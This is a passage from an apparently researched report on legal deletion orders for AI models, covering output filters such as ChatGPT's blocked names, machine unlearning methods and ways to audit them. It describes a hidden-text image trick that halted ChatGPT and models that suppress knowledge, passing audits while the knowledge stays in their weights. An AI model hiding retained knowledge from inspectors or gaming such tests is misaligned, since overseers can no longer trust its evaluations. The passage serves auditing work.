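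In the experiments, the models had to avoid disclosing information about famous people. Across ten pairs of models, the average score rose from 6.1 out of 10 with instructions alone to 9.0 with the verifier, after an average of 2.7 rounds. The comparison is also evidence against relying on text matching. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues read the answers models gave after ordinary unlearning, they found disclosures that the standard text-matching measures had missed.

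A 90% guarantee is weak protection against an injunction that penalises each violation. The guarantee also holds only if real prompts resemble the samples, and they will not if people deliberately try to extract the information. If no draft reaches the required score, the published procedure returns the best one. A developer under a court order should have the system refuse to answer instead.

The extra rounds cost money and make users wait. They can also affect safety because the final answer may differ from the first draft, so any safety classifier has to check the final version. The researchers acknowledge that the method erases nothing from the weights and cannot protect against someone with direct access to them.

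Another method, contrastive decoding, adjusts the probability of each next word using two smaller models, one trained with the disputed data and one without it. This leaves the main model unchanged, but the developer has to train a new model on the disputed data. That would be hard to defend under an order like the one against Cambridge Analytica, which covered anything derived from the data.

### How far a filter satisfies the Munich order

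Bird & Bird proposed filters as only one layer of compliance, which is sensible because no single layer is complete. LG München I listed among the facts of the case that researchers had found no method that prevents a model from generating memorised text, or blocks that text, for every kind of request.

A filter may still remove much of the legal risk from outputs. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), responsibility for an answer can pass to a user who provokes it, but not to one who asks a simple question. Developers should therefore test any filter with simple questions first. The judgment gives less guidance on users who need dozens of carefully worded attempts to get past the filter, so developers should not assume that such leaks are lawful.

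### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the practice to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed, without a court order, to filter out the false statements. The other blocked names included the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, probably also because of complaints.

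ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about Professor Turley, and according to Ars Technica, OpenAI never contacted him about it. OpenAI's block on his name stopped the chatbot from repeating the false claim, but it also stopped every true statement about him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) wrote that people who looked up his name had received error messages for more than a year.

The name "David Mayer" caused the most confusion because many people share it. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that the chat ended even when a user spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. This suggests the filter was checking the answers, whether or not it also checked the questions.

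The filter also gave outsiders a way to interrupt other people's work. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. The filter did not apply to OpenAI's service for software developers, so the same false statements might have reached the public through other companies' products.

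A better filter would have targeted the false claim only when it appeared alongside enough detail to identify the person, removed only that passage, and let the conversation continue. It would have been harder to build and would have missed some versions of the claim. The developer should also offer a way to report wrongful blocks, since people who share a protected person's name may not know why the service fails.

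### Apertus and the filter that did not arrive

Apertus is a family of open-weight models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In a usage policy quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, the developers promised a downloadable file of hashes reflecting people's deletion requests. Anyone running the model could use the file to remove personal data from its answers, and the developers advised downloading an updated file every six months.

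The developers do not appear to have released such a filter. A July 2026 copy of the model card for the first release, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, still said that none was available. The card for the next version, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, repeats this and says the developers instead try to handle requests by filtering the training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year.

The original plan had two weaknesses. First, the file might have revealed who had asked for deletion. Hashes disguise the names on a list, but anyone can hash a directory of names and look for matches. Second, nobody could have made users apply the file. One participant in the forum thread pointed out that people who receive a redistributed copy of the model do not have to accept the usage policy.

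Releasing new weights is better in principle, but Apertus 1.5 may retain personal details that Apertus 1.0 learned, because its developers continued training from the 1.0 weights. Filtering someone's details out of the new data only prevents the model from learning them again. A person who asks for deletion also has no control over users who keep the old download.

Apertus also relies on prevention. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the training program skips the correction for about one token (a word or part of a word) in every fifty, so the model is never trained to predict that token. This should interrupt the recitation of long passages. The protection is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. But passages as short as the fifteen words at issue in Munich can fit between skipped tokens.

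### An invented example with a 90-day deadline

Imagine a developer that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, of which a court finds that 0.01%, or 1 billion tokens, came from articles it had no right to use. The developer has 90 days to comply. All the figures below are invented to show how the options compare, and rest on these assumptions:

- The model has 100 billion weights and runs only on the developer's computers.
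- The disputed text consists of a million articles, spread evenly through pretraining. Finding them all takes 10 days.
- The developer has 4,096 chips free, the number used for the first Apertus. Each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour.
- Pretraining needs six operations per weight for each token.
- A filter takes 10 days to build and 15 to test, and costs $500,000.
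- Unlearning takes 20 trial runs, each as large as 1% of the original pretraining, and then 10 days to check the removal.
- After retraining, fine-tuning takes 20 days and costs $1 million.
- A full set of safety tests takes 30 days and costs $2 million.
- The steps within each option follow one another, and nothing fails.
- The service earns $10 million every 30 days, all of which stops if the developer withdraws the model.

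Pretraining then requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Together, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes 42 days and costs about $12.5 million.

| Option | Time | Cost | Would it satisfy the order? | Safety evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 35 days | $0.5 million, plus running costs | Possibly, if the order covers only outputs | Little; the filter and the system around it need tests |
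| Unlearn | 59 days | $4.5 million | Perhaps, if the order concerns influence and the court accepts an approximation | Test results for the old weights no longer suffice |
| Retrain | 102 days | $15.5 million, plus $4 million in lost income after day 90 | Yes for influence, if nothing from the old model carries over; the old weights may also have to go | All direct evidence about the old weights; refusals need training again |
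| Withdraw | 1 day | $10 million in income every 30 days | Yes, if the order concerns access; not if it requires deletion and the weights remain | None if the weights remain, but users' substitutes need their own evidence |
| Stay or licence | Unknown | Legal fees or the licence price | Only if the court or the owners agree, and only on their terms | None while the model and system stay the same |

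Leaving out the disputed data barely shortens retraining. The data makes up 0.01% of the tokens, so removing it saves about six minutes of a 42-day run. If all the articles had appeared in the last tenth of pretraining, the developer could have gone back to a model saved before that point and repeated only about four days of work. Using twice as many chips would cut the total time for full retraining to 81 days.

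The filter is fairly simple to build. A table with one eight-byte hash for each of a billion positions in the text takes 8 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. Testing the filter is harder. Suppose the developer picks 3,000 articles at random, tries to extract each one, and finds no leaks. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the articles would leak under the same test. But 0.1% of a million articles is still 1,000, and a more persistent questioner might extract others.

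If the order covers only outputs, the developer should build the filter and keep testing it. If the order also covers the weights, the developer should start the filter and the retraining together on day 10, put the filter into service on day 35, and ask the court early for at least twelve more days. The filter's test results would support that request by showing that it protected the articles better in the meantime. If the court refuses, the developer could meet the deadline by cutting its safety tests from 30 days to 18, but if a well-tested fallback model is available, it would be safer to withdraw the old model on day 90 and finish the tests.

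## Removing the influence of data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is a middle option between filtering a model's outputs and retraining it from scratch. The developer adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned from the disputed data. Some methods do this reliably, but only if the developer planned for deletion before training, for example by dividing the data among several smaller models. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply these methods afterwards to a conventionally trained model such as Llama 3 405B. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), they generally fail at modern scale even with such planning. The remaining methods are approximate, and they cost far less than retraining but do not guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

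### What would count as success

Researchers compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the removed data. The full training set is D, the part to remove is the forget set F, and the rest is the retain set R = D \ F ("D without F"). Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data randomly, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Train(D) therefore stands for the distribution of models that training on D could produce.

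Let M be the original model, drawn from Train(D), and N a new model, drawn from Train(R). Let U be the model that an unlearning method produces from M and F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call the method exact if U and N have the same distribution:

Pr[U ∈ S] = Pr[N ∈ S]

Here S can be any set of possible models, such as all those that correctly complete the first line of a certain song. If 3% of models trained without the song would complete the line, perhaps because a review quotes it, then 3% of unlearned models should too. Approximate unlearning allows a small gap. In one common version, two numbers ε and δ limit it:

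Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[N ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with U and N swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most about 3.4% of unlearned models could complete the line. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

This standard describes a method, so nobody can confirm that it has been met by inspecting a single set of weights. It also allows a correctly unlearned model to reproduce the lyrics if they appear lawfully elsewhere in R.

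Yoon and colleagues accept that one can measure the gap in either the weights or the model's behaviour. The choice matters legally because a model could answer every question as N would and still hold a copy of the lyrics in its weights, which would infringe copyright under the Munich court's reasoning.

Some methods come with a proof that they meet a particular ε and δ. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, explains that for neural networks such methods can involve further training on R with added random noise. For large language models, however, *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes formal guarantees as still elusive. A developer that tells a court it has "unlearned" some data from a chatbot will therefore usually be relying on experiments.

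### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step. It takes examples from F and shifts the weights in the direction that increases the model's error. Let x be a prompt, y the answer to forget, and p(y | x; w) the probability that a model with weights w gives that answer. The training program then minimises

L(w) = average over F of log p(y | x; w)

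so the answer becomes less likely at each step. As with subtracting a recorded correction, this does not recover the model that would have existed without F.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. As p approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps lowering p long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can lead to incoherent text and a serious loss of general ability. Gradient ascent also treats every word alike. To remove an author's year of birth, it makes both the year and the phrase "was born in" less likely, although the model needs that phrase to describe other people.

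Developers usually try to hold the rest of the model steady with a second term:

L(w) = L_forget(w) + λ · L_retain(w)

L_forget is the loss above, and λ scales the second term. L_retain can be the ordinary training error on a sample of R, or a measure of how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's on that sample. Either version protects mainly what the sample represents, so a sample without dangerous requests would do little to preserve trained refusals. The two terms can also push the same weights in opposite directions.

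Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the answer's current probability with its probability under the original weights w₀, using the ratio r = p(y | x; w) / p(y | x; w₀). The loss can be written as

L(w) = average over F of (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. The strength of the push on each example, relative to gradient ascent, is 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). At the start r is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. Once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, NPO with β = 1 pushes with only 2% of its initial strength. With β = 0.1 it still pushes with 77%, so a small β largely removes the brake. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model.

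NPO damages a model more slowly than gradient ascent does, but it still works by making particular answers unlikely. Ren and colleagues give an example from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After gradient ascent, a model answered a question wrongly when given all of it but correctly when given only part. They found no theory or direct experimental evidence that gradient ascent and its variants remove the influence of data from a language model.

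Both methods also need F itself. A developer that deletes the disputed files on the first day, as a strict reading of an order might require, can no longer use them to find and weaken what the model learned from them. The developer should ask the authority early whether it may keep a locked copy until the unlearning is finished and tested.

### Disrupting internal representations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the text into a list of numbers called a representation. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answers alone and scrambles these lists. The developer chooses a layer, a random direction u and a size c, and then minimises

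L(w) = average over F of ‖h(x; w) − c·u‖² + α · average over R of ‖h(x; w) − h(x; w₀)‖²

where h(x; w) is the chosen layer's representation of text x, and ‖…‖² is a squared distance. The first term drives every text in F towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps texts in R where the original model put them, and α sets the balance.

Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the side effect with a family in which the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same representation for both parents, so the model must give both the same occupation or none. A model never trained on data about the family could guess two different occupations. RMU can therefore make a model unhelpful on a subject without making it resemble N. It also needs careful tuning because representations grow larger in deeper layers, where a fixed c may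 be too small for training to converge.

The method that Shkabrii and colleagues published in November 2026, called PINT, avoids this collapse. It trains the model so that the final representation of the words so far reveals as little as possible about the next word in the forgotten text. The researchers measure the remaining connection with a statistic called HSIC, which is zero only when the two are independent. They prove that

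EM − EM₀ ≤ C · √HSIC

EM is the share of words in F that the model predicts correctly from the words before them. EM₀ is the share it would get right by guessing, about 1% on TOFU. C depends on the model. In the paper's simplified example, the original model predicts all nine words of an answer. After PINT, it still predicts common words such as "was" and "a", but misses "florist", "game" and "developer".

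The bound would be of little use if C grew as HSIC shrank, but in experiments on models with up to 7 billion weights, any growth in C did not cancel the improvement. The bound is an advance over methods that have none. However, it applies to how well a model can continue the original text. It doesn't limit the distance between U and N or cover questions worded differently from that text.

PINT achieved the best average balance between forgetting and general ability across eight tests. It was also the only method that passed a test in which researchers add random noise to some training examples and later check whether the noise still correlates with the model's gradients. Other methods either left a detectable trace or did more damage to the model.

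Developers sometimes apply these methods by freezing the original weights and adding a small module, known as a LoRA adapter. Ren and colleagues point out that this cannot erase anything, because the base model is unchanged. Anyone with the files could detach the adapter and recover the old model, so an adapter is little better than a filter for complying with an order that concerns the weights.

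### Why the order of training matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that no local method can achieve retrain equivalence for all models trained in stages, as language models are. Local methods, which include gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, use only gradients calculated on F. Retrain equivalence requires U's predictions to be within a small distance of N's on a set of test questions.

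Their proof uses linear regression, in which a model's predictions are simply its inputs multiplied by its weights. Suppose a developer trains one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Each stage leaves traces of the one before, so the two models end up with slightly different weights. The developer now applies gradient ascent to both, using k forgotten examples with inputs X and correct answers y. Each step changes the weights w to

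w + (2η/k) · Xᵀ(Xw − y)

where η is the step size and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. If one subtracts the second model's update from the first's, y disappears. The gap between their weights, Δ, becomes

(I + (2η/k) · XᵀX) · Δ

where I is the matrix that leaves Δ unchanged. The part of the gap that lies in the directions of the forgotten examples therefore grows at every step, and does so exponentially. If it grew by 5% a step, 50 steps would make it more than eleven times as large. Two models that keep moving apart cannot both stay close to the same N.

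The argument would hold even if the developer retrained each model in its own order, which would give two targets. The targets would stay a fixed distance apart while the models separated without limit, so at least one model would eventually leave its target. A stronger objection is that a sensible engineer would stop long before then.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested language models after only a little unlearning. They took five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned four versions of each in four stages. Three stages always came in the same order: following instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, and mathematics. The remaining stage, 4,500 examples of refusing unsafe requests, came first, second, third or last, depending on the version. The researchers then tried to unlearn the refusals. Retraining without the refusals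 would leave the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model should have the same retrained counterpart.

The versions diverged within a few steps. After one pass of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusals came first in training and by 2.9 if they came last. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by about 6 percentage points if the refusals came first but fell by more than 22 if they came third. A developer that knew only the final weights and F could not have predicted which result it would get.

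In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last. This is a problem for a developer that fine-tuned a model on disputed data just before a court intervened. But this case is also the easiest to solve another way, by returning to a copy of the model from before that stage, if the developer kept one.

The order of training also affected whether a model forgot an idea or only one wording of it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model two wordings of an unsafe answer to each of 40 prompts, then made it unlearn one of the two. Only that wording became less likely in four of six training orders, while both did in the other two.

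These experiments removed a whole stage of fine-tuning with very uniform answers, so the figures may not apply to a forget set of newspaper articles scattered through months of pretraining. The researchers compared the versions with one another but did not measure how close each came to a retrained model. Their results show that the versions can't all match a retrained model, but can't be used to rank them by how close each comes.

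The result leaves developers three options. They can use a method that draws on data from R as well as F, change the original training to prepare for deletion, or use a certified procedure that relies on stronger assumptions or fuller access to the model and data. Adding a retain term to gradient ascent is a step towards the first option, but Yu and colleagues warn that difficult requests may need so much retained data that the method no longer saves much work.

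Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, showed a similar limit with a different argument. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest number in its data will store 3 whether it was trained on {3, 5} or {3, 9}. If someone asks the developer to remove the 3, the updated model should store 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. But the original model and the data to be removed (the forget set) are identical in both cases, so no method can choose correctly without more information.

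Radić and colleagues prove that several standard learning methods have this problem and that the model would have to remember more of its training data to avoid it. They leave open how this limit applies to modern language models, which already memorise a good deal. Their result does not rule out success when the model contains the information the method needs. But it gives developers a reason to keep the lawful part of their training data, and regulators a reason to hesitate before ordering the whole dataset deleted.

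### Teaching a fresh model from the old one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the weights instead of repairing them. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, planning to remove the Korean afterwards. They trained a second model on the English alone to serve as N, then trained the bilingual model to imitate N's outputs until the two matched almost perfectly.

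The models matched only superficially. When the researchers trained both on some Korean text, the bilingual one recovered the language much faster. But a model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs picked up N's behaviour without the hidden knowledge of Korean, and it learned Korean about as slowly as N.

A developer facing an order does not have N, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used an approximately unlearned model as the teacher. To save computing time, they started the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

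v = (1 − a) · w + a · b · n

Here w is the teacher's weights, n is random noise, b sets the size of the noise, and v is the student's starting weights. When a is 0, the student starts as a copy of the teacher. When a and b are both 1, it starts from scratch. Damaging the weights more made the removal more durable but required more training to restore the student's other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, and used 60–80% as much compute. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

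In the earlier invented example, pretraining took 42 days of a 102-day retraining plan. If the saving carried over to a model of that size, which nobody has shown, pretraining would take 25 to 34 days and the whole plan 85 to 94 days. The first round of unlearning would add to that, so the developer might still miss the 90-day deadline.

The results were weaker on an existing model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. The method made hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity harder to recover, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

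The FTC's older wording might also cover a distilled model, because the student learns from the old model's answers. The distillation experiments removed a skill, such as Korean or multiplication, whereas most orders about data concern particular files.

### How far the experiments are from a leading model

| Work | Largest models | What the models had to forget | Was there a model trained without it? |
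|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Foote and colleagues | 100 million weights from scratch; 2 billion for an existing model | Korean, multiplication and division; hazardous knowledge | Yes for the small models, no for the existing one |
| Yu and colleagues | 14 billion | A stage of safety training | No; they compared training orders |
| Shkabrii and colleagues | 7 billion in the main comparisons; 70 billion in a test of scaling | Personal information, hazardous knowledge, books, news and planted noise | In some of the tests |
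| *Hubble* (2025) | 8 billion, trained on up to 500 billion tokens | Passages, biographies and other inserted text | Yes |

*Hubble* is the closest to a realistic legal case. It pretrained pairs of models from scratch, inserting known texts into the data for one model and leaving them out for the other. The second model shows what unlearning should achieve, a comparison researchers almost never have for a commercial model. *Hubble* tried three unlearning methods on the first model, and none made it match the second.

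Most other studies use smaller tasks. *SHRED* (2026) tested its method on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) still relied on two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE. In TOFU, the model has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of a set of invented facts it has just learned in fine-tuning. MUSE is built on books and news articles. A court is more likely to be interested in real articles used in pretraining, which have copies and summaries all over the internet.

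Leading models can be several times larger than any in these experiments. The test of PINT on a 70-billion-weight model shows that engineers can run such a method on a fairly large model, but not that the result would match a retrained one. To find out, someone would have to train a large model twice, which might cost more than complying by retraining.

More encouragingly, *Hubble* found that finished models, at least those with a billion weights, had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining. A developer might use such evidence to show that a model is anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test. It would not help under the FTC's deletion formula, because text that a model can no longer reproduce may still have influenced its weights.

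### A court can order deletion and receive a refusal

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for several different goals. Deleting a dataset's influence means producing a model like N. Suppressing a topic means making the model unlikely to produce certain content, and somebody has to decide what the topic includes. A request to forget Stephen King could cover biographical facts, the novels, quotations or films based on them. Training a model to refuse only teaches it to say that it doesn't know or won't answer.

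Suppose a developer trains a model on worked solutions to 10,000 mathematics problems, which it copied from a competitor's AI without permission. A court orders the developer to remove the solutions' influence from the model. The developer fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to those problems and shows the court that the model now solves none of them. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Solves the 10,000 listed problems | Solves new problems of similar difficulty |
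|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% |
| Trained to refuse | 0% | 60% |
| Retrained without the solutions | 40% | 40% |

The refusing model keeps the whole advantage that the developer gained from the copied solutions. This advantage shows up on the new problems, so a court that tests only the listed problems would miss it. The refusing model also performs worse on the listed problems than a model that had never encountered the solutions, so a score of zero should make a judge suspicious.

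Some benchmarks make it easy to confuse suppressing what a model learned from data with removing the data's influence. TOFU compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the data, but Yoon and colleagues found later papers that used its questions and left out the comparison. WMDP measures whether a model gives fewer correct answers about biological, chemical and cyber threats, and RWKU tests whether it still reveals facts about the real world. Neither uses a retrained model, so a good score on them is useful evidence of suppression but does not show that a developer has removed a dataset's influence.

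Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that keeping information from users is often enough. That is reasonable when an order only prohibits a chatbot from reciting a song. But it does not address the competitor's complaint about the skill in the example, or Commissioner Slaughter's argument that companies should not profit from such algorithms.

True deletion has its own drawback, because a model that has lost reliable information about a person may generate false information instead. Yoon and colleagues regard this as a separate problem, since N might do the same. It would be the more important problem for someone like Brian Hood, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a convicted criminal.

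### What a model can generate after a perfect deletion

Even exact unlearning would not solve the Spiderman problem, in which a model draws a character without having learned from the copyrighted pictures. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs of the character, perhaps taken at Disney World. The model can still draw something that a court might consider substantially similar to Disney's character.

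The same is true of personal data. A model that has never encountered a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user enters someone's age and address, the model may also use what it has learned about similar people to infer that the person probably has an illness, even if that person's own records were not in the training data. A user can also enter the deleted information in a conversation, and the model will then use it as if the developer had never removed it.

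Removing more data would reduce these risks, but it is hard to know how much to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a woman's request to remove pictures of herself should cover family photographs, or street scenes in which she appears in the background. If the developer removes too few pictures, the model may still be able to reproduce her face, but a broader removal would include other people's pictures and could weaken unrelated abilities.

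A developer also cannot easily use a retrained model to prove its innocence. Bogen and colleagues argue that even if a model trained without an artist's picture still generates a similar one, the picture could still have caused the resemblance, because other copies or imitations of it may remain in R. If the retrained model does not generate a similar picture, that is only weak evidence that the artist's picture caused the original resemblance, since two models trained on identical data can give different outputs for the same request.

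The law does not always require deletion. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that Google had to remove certain links from the results it showed in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the information they led to. An order to an AI developer could similarly cover only the model's answers. But to protect a patient whose records were used to train a medical chatbot, the order would have to cover both the records' influence on the weights and what the chatbot may say about the patient.

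## Checking a model after unlearning

If the developer of that medical chatbot reports that the model has unlearned the patients' records, an inspector needs to check whether the records' influence is gone and whether anything else changed. The same inspection should cover both, because adjusting the weights to remove the records can also affect the safeguards. A small adjustment may leave the records recoverable, while a large one may also make the chatbot stop refusing dangerous questions about drugs. If separate teams checked privacy and safety, a developer could pass each check with a different version of the model.

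*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides them into behavioural tests, which examine a model's answers, and parametric tests, which examine its internals. Behavioural tests are easier to arrange, but they depend on answers that the developer controls. Most published experiments use small image classifiers or language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, so their figures may not apply to a leading model.

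### When a score is too low

In an invented example, an inspector writes 200 questions about the patients' records, each with four possible answers. The original chatbot gets 70% right. A chatbot retrained without the records would get 30%, slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing, because some answers follow from general medical knowledge. The unlearned chatbot gets 2%.

The unlearned chatbot answered 4 of 200 questions correctly. A model that picked answers at random would get about 50 right and would almost never get as few as 4, so the chatbot must be refusing to answer or avoiding the correct option. Deletion would explain a fall from 70% to 30%, but the score fell to 2%, so the developer must have done something besides deleting.

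The developer might have removed the records and then trained the chatbot to refuse, so the score doesn't prove that the records are still in the weights. To check, the inspector could briefly train both chatbots on related material. If the unlearned one returns to 65% while the retrained one reaches only 35%, the unlearned one had kept the information. A score of exactly 30% wouldn't prove that the records were gone, because a developer that knew the questions could adjust the model until it got that score. The inspector should therefore keep the questions secret.

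If there is no retrained version of the large model, a developer can train two small models with its usual process, one with the disputed data and one without, then apply its unlearning method to the first and compare the result with the second. This tests the method, but not the large model. The small models should go through their training stages in the same order as the large one, because Yu and colleagues showed that the order affects what unlearning does. Several runs of each would show how much the scores vary by chance.

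### Asking the same question many times

A chatbot normally chooses each word at random, with likelier words chosen more often, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers usually test unlearned models in a simpler way, by always taking the likeliest word. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what this misses. They collected 200 answers to each question and estimated how revealing the worst of *k* answers would be. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and *c* of *n* answers leak, the chance of at least one leak among *k* of them is

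1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 200 answers leak, a user who asks once has a 1% chance of getting the information, but a user who asks 64 times has a 54% chance.

The table gives results for a model with a billion weights on TOFU, the benchmark of questions about invented authors. Each figure is the share of questions for which at least one of the model's answers revealed the removed fact.

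| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Even the retrained model produced most of the facts, because a model can produce many correct answers by chance in 128 attempts. In another test, the removed news article reported that Polish bus route 666 would be renumbered 669. A model retrained without the article still gave 669 in one of 64 answers. An inspector who counts every correct answer as a leak would therefore fail a perfectly retrained model. The fair test compares the unlearned model with the retrained model after the same number of attempts, and NPO fails this test.

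RULE has the opposite problem. Its leakage is near zero, which makes it a real case like the invented score of 2%. It repeatedly samples the model, finds the answers that reveal the most, and trains the model against those too. Reisizadeh and colleagues count the low leakage as success, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep something secret. If an order requires the developer to remove the data's influence, a score so far below the retrained model's is a sign of suppression.

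A score close to guessing can also mislead. After NPO, a 7-billion-weight model got 26% on four-option questions about biological threats, as if it knew nothing. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose that option more than 90% of the time, and when asked for free text it produced gibberish. Inspectors need to read some of the answers as well as count the correct ones. They should also test the model with the service's own settings, because leakage rose most when the model could choose from a wider range of unlikely words.

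### Bringing removed material back

Further training can bring back material that a model no longer reveals, even when people ask repeatedly. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried six unlearning methods on Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. One method, a form of gradient ascent, lowered the model's accuracy on the data to be removed from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the step size. A single round of training on that data restored accuracy to about 77%.

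This is a harsh test, because even a model that had never encountered the data would learn something from it. The inspector should give a model retrained without the data the same extra training and compare how quickly the two improve. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared small image classifiers in this way. Models unlearned by gradient ascent or by estimating each example's influence recovered quite differently from a retrained one. Only models unlearned by further training on the retained data recovered similarly.

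*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle both images and text, uses a fairer version. It trains the model on facts related to the removed material but never on the test questions, so any correct answer must come from what the model kept or can infer. Some methods do well under these conditions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed five topics from a model and then retrained it on two of them. On 60 questions about the other three, the model got 3 right after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. With a competing method, scores returned to 58% in a similar test.

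Durable removal is still unusual. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that outperformed competing methods on the TOFU benchmark, but its performance dropped after one round of training on the removed data. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Most methods mainly change the directions in which a model's internal representations vary most, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes in directions with less variation last longer.

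Compression can undo unlearning without any training. To run a model on a cheaper computer, people often store each weight with 4 bits, which allows 16 values. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds both to 0.5, the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression restored much of the removed information in one test, whereas the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* let nothing return at 8 or 4 bits. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because users who only want a smaller file may restore the data by accident.

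Passing the compression test is weak evidence by itself. Xu and colleagues found that some unlearned models had collapsed and could no longer do even unrelated tasks. Compression and clever prompting recovered nothing from these models, but further training restored both their general ability and the removed data. A badly damaged model can therefore still contain everything the developer was supposed to delete. In one case, the removal seemed permanent and the rest of the model still worked, a combination the researchers describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

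### What a membership test can disprove

A membership test tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data, often from how confidently the model handles it. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses such tests to check claims about ε, the limit on how much an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one.

Their auditor sets aside some batches of data and, in each run, adds a random half of them to the training set. The developer's procedure trains a model and then unlearns those batches. The auditor uses the finished model to guess which batches were unlearned and which were never used, and may skip any it is unsure about. Random guessing would be right about half the time. If the auditor does better than the claimed ε allows, the true ε must be larger.

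Methods with a mathematical guarantee passed, with very small lower bounds on ε. For methods without one, including gradient ascent, the bounds often exceeded 50. An ε of 50 would allow some results to be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so it offers no protection.

The test can disprove a claim but can't prove one, since a low bound may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. It also requires the developer to train a model and apply unlearning to it many times. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it on a collection of small images and the text of Shakespeare. An auditor of a leading model could afford to run the test only on a smaller version of it.

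### Answers that a developer can fake

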